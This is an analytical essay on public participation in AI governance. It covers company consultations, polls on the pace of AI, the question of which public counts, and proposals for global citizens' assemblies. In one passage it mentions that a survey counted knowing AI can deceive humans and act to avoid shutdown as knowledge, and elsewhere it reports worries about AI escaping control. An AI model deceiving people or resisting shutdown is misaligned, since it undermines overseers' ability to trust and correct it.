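OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design ways of gathering public input. *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI should follow. Suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, when it may give medical advice, and whom an image generator should depict when asked for "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only model behaviour, because OpenAI could test changes to that directly.

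The same announcement said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". The grants did not cover those decisions, and OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the winning teams learned, out of nearly 1,000 that applied. Some of their findings could make it harder to train a model on public opinion. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which made them more enthusiastic about what models do. One team nevertheless produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

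OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. By early 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August 2025 it published the results of a larger effort to compare public preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had picked, and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were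 mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec, but the study measured only their agreement with one model's interpretation of it, on prompts and answers that the company had supplied. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected this interpretation.

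The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a person and some by a model, and sent them through internal review. Reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also said that it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-priority rules, so the public had least influence over the rules that override all others.

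Some of this caution was reasonable. A participant judging one conversation about politics has no reason to consider what happens if a million people get the same tailored message, while OpenAI's reviewers do. But a company that expects participants to miss such things could brief them first, as a citizens' assembly does. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

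### Deliberation at Meta and across the industry

Meta's forums gave participants more opportunity to think. In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a deliberative poll in which participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should advise and interact with people.

The same laboratory later organised an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with several companies including Meta. In a shared forum, no single company can tailor the questions to its own product. However, responsibility is also shared, so each company can wait for the others to act on the results. Another limitation is that participants discussed how agents should behave on the assumption that the companies would build them.

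### Interviews with 81,000 users

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to talk to an AI interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked a fixed list of questions and followed up on the answers. Other versions of Claude sorted the results into categories.

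The largest group, 19 per cent, mainly wanted help to do better work. Unreliable answers were the most common worry, at 27 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy at 22 per cent. About 15 per cent worried about governance, including weak laws and a lack of democratic oversight, and 7 per cent about AI escaping control or causing extinction. Another 12 per cent thought AI was too restricted.

Respondents could bring up the pace of development when asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values, but none of the main questions that Anthropic reports asked about pace directly. Anthropic notes that its respondents already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears.

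The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans online for Anthropic, weighting the responses to match the population. Anthropic (2026) reports that 27 per cent chose slowing AI development for safety as one of the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. The most common choice, at 47 per cent, was holding companies legally liable for harm. People who used AI every day at work and at home were much less inclined to want development slowed or stopped. A company that learned about the public only from its users would therefore probably underestimate support for a slowdown, however many users it interviewed.

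Only 15 per cent of those surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that weakens its own case for making these decisions. It says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but it has not promised to follow the answers from either the interviews or the survey.

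| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Were pace or limits open? | Had the company promised to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner, though participants added statements | Limits on a chatbot's answers | To train a model, but not to deploy it |
| Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI, though teams could add their own | Limits on a model's behaviour | No |
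| Collective alignment | OpenAI | Limits on a model's answers | No |
| Meta's Community Forums | Meta and Stanford | Limits on a chatbot's behaviour | No, the results were advisory |
| Industry-Wide Forum | Stanford and the companies | Limits on what agents may do | No, the results were advisory |
| Interviews with Claude users | Anthropic | Only if respondents raised them | No |
| Survey of Americans | Anthropic | Yes, slowing down was one possible answer | No |

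Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing a decision to the public is stronger when the decision affects people outside the company, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and the structure of the companies. Most of the exercises above were about how a chatbot talks, where the public's claim is weakest by these criteria because a dissatisfied user can often switch to another chatbot.

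### What practitioners say

Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied why companies so rarely hand over power. For *Going public* (2023), they interviewed nine people who worked at commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023.

The practitioners mostly approved of public participation but could describe few examples from their own companies. They mentioned consultation most often, usually with specialists rather than the public. Many had agreed to an interview because the subject interested them, so if even they knew of little participation, there was probably not much of it. However, the interviews took place before the exercises of 2023, and twelve people are too few to represent the industry.

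Their explanations are less out of date than their examples. Participation takes time and money, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. Staff had to justify it as a source of revenue. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, since competitors might use it and journalists might criticise it. One person remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Although this is a single anecdote, it describes something a company can do at level 1 but not at level 3.

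The interviewees also found it harder to consult people about general-purpose AI than about a particular product. Patients can say a lot about an app that schedules their appointments, but it is much less clear what to ask them about a model that might write poems, diagnose illnesses and hack servers. One general discussion of AI's benefits and harms produced nothing the company thought it could use. This may explain why later exercises kept to specific chatbot answers, where people could see what they were judging.

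Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in these companies is piecemeal and "confers no decision-making power to participants". Most interviewees wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation, and two suggested copying the way American regulators involve patients in approving medical devices. One warned that companies would look for ways around any such rule.

### Market research, distraction or practice

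The milder of two charges critics make against these exercises is that they are market research. That description fits Anthropic's interviews fairly well, since the company asked its customers what they wanted and used the answers to improve its product. This is fine unless the company cites the answers as public permission for what it does, which would be misleading. VentureBeat's headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* raised a similar doubt about the grants.

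The more serious criticism is that these exercises distract people from regulation. A legislator who hears that 1,000 citizens helped write a model's rules may think the problem is under control. Some organisers share this concern. Huang and colleagues admit that their work did not cover the company's governance and might draw attention away from it. OpenAI described its grants as complementing regulation, not replacing it.

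Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes cost substantially less than complying with regulation, being broken up under antitrust law or losing the public's trust. This argument may well persuade executives to try such a process, but it unintentionally helps critics because it also gives executives a reason to offer the public a forum in the hope of avoiding a law.

There is little sign so far that companies have prevented regulation by organising public input. California, New York and the European Union have all passed AI laws since Anthropic and OpenAI began their experiments with public input in 2023. Those laws might have been stricter without the experiments, but lobbying and objections from two governors are enough to explain why the American ones were weakened.

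Defenders reply that the exercises improve models and build methods that governments can use later. Some evidence supports the first claim, since the model trained on the public constitution was less biased. Ovadya and colleagues support the second, arguing that companies can experiment faster than governments and know more about the decisions involved. The grant teams published their code, and techniques for finding agreement between hostile groups would be useful to parliaments.

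This defence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. An organisation learning to share power should start with advice and small decisions, then move on to larger or more binding decisions. The companies have since improved their consultations by recruiting more people in more countries and using more sophisticated software, but nothing in the table goes beyond level 1, and they have given up no more control.

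### Where else the public could come in

Companies usually run exercises like these late, when they already have a model and want to adjust its behaviour. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole development process for earlier points at which people might reasonably have a say.

The first decision on Bachmann and colleagues' list is whether anyone should build an AI system for a given purpose at all. If so, somebody has to choose the training data, decide who labels it and what to do when labellers disagree, pick a model architecture, and define what the training rewards. These technical choices involve trade-offs between, for example, accuracy, fairness and cost. The public can have a view on how much energy an architecture should be allowed to use, or whether anyone must be able to explain its results, without understanding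 how it works. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that groups with technical expertise could represent people on such points.

They analyse these choices with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theorists write down conditions a fair rule should meet, then check which rules meet them. One common condition is that swapping two voters' ballots should not change the result. Another is that an option should never lose because more people came to support it.

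Picking 95 ideas from a list of 275 statements is this kind of problem, and anyone can examine the rule that Huang and colleagues used and argue for a different one. OpenAI's internal review had no fixed rule connecting the participants' rankings to the changes that the reviewers accepted, so there is no rule to test. This is an argument for level 2, where a company has to state in advance the grounds on which it will overrule people.

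Bachmann and colleagues also recognise that someone must decide how much each group's preferences count. They want a democratic body, perhaps a council advised by experts, to make that decision, so that nobody can overrule the public by calling a choice technical.

The paper's framework fits some priorities better than others. A hospital can ask whether to use AI for triage, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the question of whether to build it covers almost every use at once. The framework's stages of development also leave out pace, since people could approve every stage and still object that the company was moving through them too fast. The paper deliberately proposes no institutions, so it leaves open what would make a company accept the result.

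### The company that always obeys

A company can follow every public vote it holds and still make major decisions without public input. A hypothetical company might hold a monthly vote among 1,000 people chosen by lottery, brief them well, publish all the data and be bound by its charter to accept the result, but only ever ask how its chatbot should talk. Participants might vote for shorter answers one month and fewer compliments the next, and the company might make both changes within a day, while automating half of its research without a vote.

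This company is at level 4 for decisions about the chatbot's manner, well above the forums run by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. Its participants have real power over those decisions, and it has never ignored a vote. Judged only on whether it acted on what people told it, the company would get full marks.

Ovadya and colleagues answer that the levels apply to one area of decision at a time. The company is at level 4 on manners and level 0 on automating research, and an honest report would give both. But nothing requires the company to mention the 0 when it advertises the 4. Even level 5 would not solve the problem, because participants would control how the votes worked only within the area the company had chosen.

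The company could fairly say that one binding vote is better than none. It could also say that the public is not ready to decide how fast AI research should go. That might be true, but the company has never tested this assumption and benefits from it. It could test it by letting the 1,000 people choose one question a year themselves, with their answer treated as advice at first if a binding result seemed too dangerous. If they chose the automation of research, the company would have to explain publicly why it was ignoring them. If they chose the chatbot's manner again, the company's own choice of that topic would look much less self-serving.

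If a company lets the public vote on its AI's manners and repeatedly follows the results, people may come to trust the company on other matters too. That trust would be based on decisions that required the company to give up almost nothing.

### Measured against the three tests

Participants in these exercises could not require a company to explain why it had rejected their views, let alone penalise it. OpenAI explained some of its reasoning voluntarily. A company could go further by promising participants a written reply to each proposal and paying an outside body to check it. That promise would still be weak because the company could withdraw it, just as it can rewrite a safety policy.

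The exercises do better on transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI both released data from their work on model behaviour, so critics can rerun the analysis and disagree with it. Outsiders know less about what happened inside the companies afterwards, and the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed saw little reason for their employers to say more.

How representative the results are depends on whom the company invited. Anthropic's 1,002 participants resembled adult Americans in several ways, but they did not include people who had not heard of generative AI. Its 80,508 interviewees represented only Claude users who were willing to talk to it. OpenAI lists Portugal among its participants' countries, so a translator in Lisbon could have taken part. She might have told OpenAI how its model should discuss an election, but OpenAI would not have asked her whether it should release the model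 that took her work.

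## Which public counts

Anthropic asked American adults in one exercise and its own users in another, while OpenAI asked people in 19 countries who could read English. A vote can't settle whom to ask, because holding a vote already requires a list of voters. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings complained in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

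In Ireland, for example, the majority view on independence depended on which area was counted. At the general election of 1918, most Irish constituencies elected members who wanted independence. Most people in the six counties that became Northern Ireland wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, but two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had majorities for leaving it. A referendum on the border would have raised the same problem, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote in it.

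The all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, is circular. A translator in Lisbon loses income only if a company releases its model, so nobody can finish the list of affected people until the decision has been made. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) concluded that a consistent version has to include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which means nearly everybody on nearly every question. The all-subjected principle gives a shorter list, but only by accepting the existing borders that determine who can give orders to whom.

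### Four possible publics

| Public | Best reason to ask it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's users | They know the product, and the company can reach them | People who avoid the product, can't get it, or lose work to it without using it |
| Citizens of the company's home country | Their legislature and courts can make the company obey | For an American company, about 96 per cent of humanity |
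| Everyone affected | They bear the consequences | Nobody in principle, though in practice anyone the organisers fail to identify |
| People not yet born | They will live with the results for longest | Everyone alive now, if only the unborn count |

The unborn are the hardest group to include, since someone else must always speak for them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. These arrangements may make people more patient, but they don't reveal what future people want. An advocate for future people could oppose fast AI development because it might kill everyone, or support it because a delay might postpone cures for generations. Future people might also vastly outnumber the living, so whoever voted on their behalf could outvote everyone else.

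Different decisions can have different publics. Users have a fair claim to say how a chatbot should talk to them, but no better claim than anyone else to decide whether a company may release a model that helps people make poisons. The people with the power to enforce a decision about such a release, mostly Americans, are a small part of the people at risk.

### Whom people would trust to decide

Most surveys on who should control AI come from the United States, and their results differ a good deal. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), by three researchers at the think tank RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. It asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Respondents could pick only one answer, and the most common was "none of the above", ahead of options that included the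 US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents distrusted everyone on the list, which offered neither independent experts nor a citizens' assembly. More than half of those who picked another option chose one of the two partnerships. This is surprising, because 72 per cent of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

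The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted in September and October 2025. The top three answers to who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Respondents had first read descriptions of the technology, including a statement that many researchers thought AI as good as human experts could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The descriptions mentioned benefits as well as risks, but most people answer surveys without first reading a briefing hosted by a campaign group.

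Independent experts were also well ahead in Anthropic's survey of Americans. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide, and not many more trusted the federal government or international bodies. Yet 71 per cent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. These results are compatible, because people can want the government to supervise an industry without much trusting the government.

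Fathom's *AI Governance* reports much higher trust, at 71 per cent for independent experts, 61 per cent for technology companies and 51 per cent for federal agencies. The gap is more likely to come from how the pollsters asked and counted than from a fourfold difference in opinion between two American samples. Someone who trusts companies "somewhat", for example, can be included in one total and not in another. Experts came first in both surveys, so their lead is better established than any of the percentages.

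Trust in government also depends on who is in office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February survey of American adults, reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked which level of government should take the lead, 52 per cent of the whole sample chose the federal government.

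Britons have similar doubts. TechRound reports a nationally representative poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89 per cent supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers and 84 per cent feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia were the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI. Some of those governments face little electoral competition, so people can evidently trust a government they would find hard to remove, or at least tell pollsters that they do.

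### Changing only the decision-maker

Surveys of trust don't show whether people would accept the same decision more readily from one body than from another, but an experiment could. Researchers might describe the same six-week delay in training an AI model to four equal, randomly assigned groups, but tell each group that a different body had ordered it (the company, Congress, a UN agency or a citizens' assembly). Any large difference in acceptance would then be due to who had ordered the delay.

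Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) ran a similar experiment on EU policymaking. They told 572 people online that EU politicians, an AI system, or the two together would make policy, and measured how legitimate people found citizens' say in the decision (input), the process (throughput) and the results (output). Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and the results about as highly when politicians had AI help as when they didn't. They tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. This suggests that people may accept considerable machine or expert assistance as long as someone they can vote out remains in charge, though EU policy is a rather different question from the pace of AI research.

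### Whether people want it slower

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026), the journalist Justin Hendrix compares five national polls from that year.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
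| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% too fast |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |

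Quinnipiac and CBS offered similar choices about a week apart, and their results differ by 22 points. With margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points, chance would normally explain a gap of only about 4 points (√(3.5² + 2.5²)). The most obvious difference is that Quinnipiac gave a reason, checking for safety, for stopping and slowing down but not for carrying on. Support for stopping was 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 per cent in the CBS poll. A poll with the option to "keep the current pace so that patients get new treatments sooner" would probably have found less support for a slowdown.

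A poll question can also combine two issues. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction while the country puts safeguards in place. Someone who objected only to a data centre next door might well have said yes. Questions that mention a trade-off are more useful. Public Citizen cites a Gallup survey, published in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

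People can also support a slowdown without making it their top priority. Respondents to Anthropic's survey chose legal liability for companies far more often than slower development. In summary, most Americans think AI is moving too fast and would accept slower progress in exchange for safety, but many would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause.

### What a majority in a poll can settle

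A poll can show perceived legitimacy, or something close to it. If few people trust companies to decide, a company that claims broad public backing for its decisions is factually wrong. Governments can also use polls to learn which arrangements people are likely to resist.

But an uninformed majority can't settle which policy is right, because some of its reasons may be mistaken. People who want a pause may be imagining six weeks or ten years, and may not have considered whether other countries would join. The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated several approaches separately, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, and more than that supported regulating AI like ordinary software. Over a third must therefore have supported both heavy regulation and treating AI like ordinary software, which would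 be hard to combine.

Lack of knowledge is not the only reason people fear AI. In the same survey, those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do were more worried about the risks, while those who scored lowest were the most inclined to leave decisions to the companies. The test itself may explain part of this result. It counted people as knowledgeable if they recognised that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether they had heard worrying news about AI.

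Polls can't settle who has the right to decide either. If a poll found that most Americans wanted Congress to set the pace of AI for the whole world, it would show what Americans want without resolving the boundary problem. Indians might answer differently, and a third poll couldn't settle whose answer should count.

### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

The United Nations, the only body that includes nearly every country, launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. After consultations on several continents, governments met in Geneva for two days in July 2026, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The next session is in New York on 3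 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on what to prioritise.

A separate scientific panel of 40 researchers supplies evidence. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the G7's June meeting, where heads of state met with technology executives without the rest of the world taking part.

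Countries take part in the Dialogue on formally equal terms, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same standing as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Center on International Cooperation sees universality as both the source of the Dialogue's legitimacy and its greatest difficulty, because a text that every government can accept may contain very little. Protecting children from AI, a recurring theme in Geneva, is a worthwhile aim, but no government would have objected to it. The pace of development is a much harder subject, and the United States, which has the most advanced companies, is wary of the whole enterprise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

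Governments also speak for people who never chose them. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a recent count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to involve citizens directly in international AI governance, through local "community assemblies" and a global deliberation. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the People's Panel around the British summit in 2023. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Ugandan Women in AI.

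The campaign published recommendations in July 2026 for how the next Dialogue could support such a track, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. A toolkit lets a village hold a discussion without waiting for the Dialogue in New York. But only villages where somebody already cares about AI will use it, so local assemblies can't replace a worldwide lottery. Their conclusions will also have no official standing at the Dialogue in May unless the UN agrees to hear them.

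### Six people for a continent

The Africa Public Interest AI Council is a smaller response to the same exclusion. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the Samawati Collective set it up with support from the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network that George Soros founded. Its six members work in fields such as journalism, language technology and digital finance. Over an initial two-year term, they will commission research, hold public discussions and advise governments.

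Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data centre capacity. A study the council cites found that leading language models supported only 42 of roughly 2,000 African languages. Kofi Yeboah of the Mozilla Foundation told The Standard that "a gap in who decides is harder to close" than the gap in infrastructure.

Nobody in Africa elected the council, and a foreign donor helps pay for it, though its founders promise independence from funders, governments and businesses. It claims to speak for ordinary Africans, who may accept or reject that claim, as with other claims of the kind Saward describes. This is still better than having nobody speak for them, provided that governments don't treat the six specialists as a substitute for consulting anyone else.

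### A consultation through chatbots

Hélène Landemore has a far larger plan. She had already called for assemblies on AI with two colleagues (Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*), but she now thinks there may be too little time to start with one. In Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes three tiers:

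1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people worldwide what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models turn the answers into a draft "global constitution", with regional differences shown.
2. People then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the reasons the models gave.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly uses the results to ratify, amend or replace the text.

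Each tier can overrule the one before it, so the world would have an early result if time ran out and could replace it with a better one if time allowed. Landemore would also ask what people want AI to do for them, "if anything", which lets them answer that they want nothing.

The companies would pay for the first tier and run it, because only they have the reach. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Gemini has more than 900 million. Even if no one used more than one of them, they would reach about 2.9 billion people, or roughly 35 per cent of humanity. Landemore concedes that the sample would be unrepresentative and the text's legitimacy limited. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the texts. This shows that a text can become more legitimate, but it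 doesn't make the first version legitimate, and the excluded women had to campaign for decades to get it changed.

She looks to the UN to convene the final assembly and to keep the companies that started the process from owning it. But by then the companies would have chosen the order of the questions and written the software used to ask them. An independent body could reduce this problem by setting the questions before the first interview and paying for the work from a common fund that the companies paid into.

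The summary would also reflect the models' values. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and they tended to narrow the world's range of moral views. If a million people wrote that a machine should never give religious rulings because only God's law has that authority, a model might summarise them as wanting "cultural sensitivity", and they would hardly recognise the result. Landemore suggests having several models argue over the draft, which would at least leave a record of their disagreements but wouldn't expose a bias they all share. A better check would be to show each draft to a random sample of the people whose views it summarises and publish how many think it left out their main point.

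People in authoritarian states would have reason to lie. A dissident who tells a chatbot that her government should have no control over AI has to trust that the company won't keep her answer or hand it over. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so a Chinese company would have to run the interviews there, under China's censorship rules. Organisers could collect answers without names and report results from those countries separately, with a warning that the answers may not be honest. They could also interview emigrants, who can speak freely but aren't typical of the people who stayed.

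### An assembly on the pace of AI

About a month after Landemore published that plan, she and Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly specifically on the pace of AI development. They argue from game theory, comparing the race between Washington and Beijing, and the race between companies within it, to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

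Suppose two countries each choose between pacing and racing, with these invented payoffs for the one making the choice:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3. A country should pace if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will too. Because that confidence is enough without force, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that both sides believe. But if racing while the rival paces is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone won't help.

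The game the governments are playing depends on how they value a lead in AI. Landemore and Tang think a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. Donald Trump seems to disagree. Hendrix quotes him as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A credible witness might reassure a president who fears that China will cheat, but would do little to persuade one who wants to win.

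A global assembly is feasible, at least on a small scale. In 2021, organisers used a lottery and a map weighted by population to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate crisis. In an assembly of 1,000 drawn that way, India and China would have more than 170 members each, the United States about 42 and Portugal one. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that organisers were then setting up, with climate as its first subject.

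Landemore and Tang want their assembly to be independent of both laboratories and governments, but 170 members would come from China and return to live under its government afterwards. Beijing could stop them from taking part or tell them what to say. Secret ballots would hide their votes, but not what they said in discussion.

Such an assembly, made up of a thousand people picked by lottery, couldn't inspect a data centre, so it would depend on technical staff to determine whether a country was cheating. It could more plausibly decide how much risk justifies a slowdown, which is a question of values on which neither government would accept the other's answer.

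*World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a world assembly held too early could do harm. An assembly on the climate in the early 1970s might have treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later, and people might have cited that conclusion for years. The post also predicts that AI safety will come up in only a few countries unless organisers raise it. Organisers could reasonably include it in the briefing, but if members in Nairobi then care more about whether AI understands their languages, the organisers ought to report that as the result. Fixing a date for a second assembly would address much of the concern about timing.

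### Why a government would listen

Landemore doesn't expect courts to enforce a global constitution for AI. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate every day but which campaigners have cited to good effect for decades. A country that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research, chips or computing power.

The comparison makes the plan look somewhat stronger than it is. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, and later turned much of it into treaties. Governments would not have voted for a text from chatbot users or an assembly. Only the countries that control the chips and the research could impose the penalties, and the United States is very unlikely to cut off its own supply.

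Domestic pressure may be a more realistic route. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and says they should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A union or a church can keep raising the same question with a legislator until the next election, long after an assembly has ended. If one of the 42 American members persuaded her union in Ohio to take up the assembly's demand, her senator would have a reason to read that demand.
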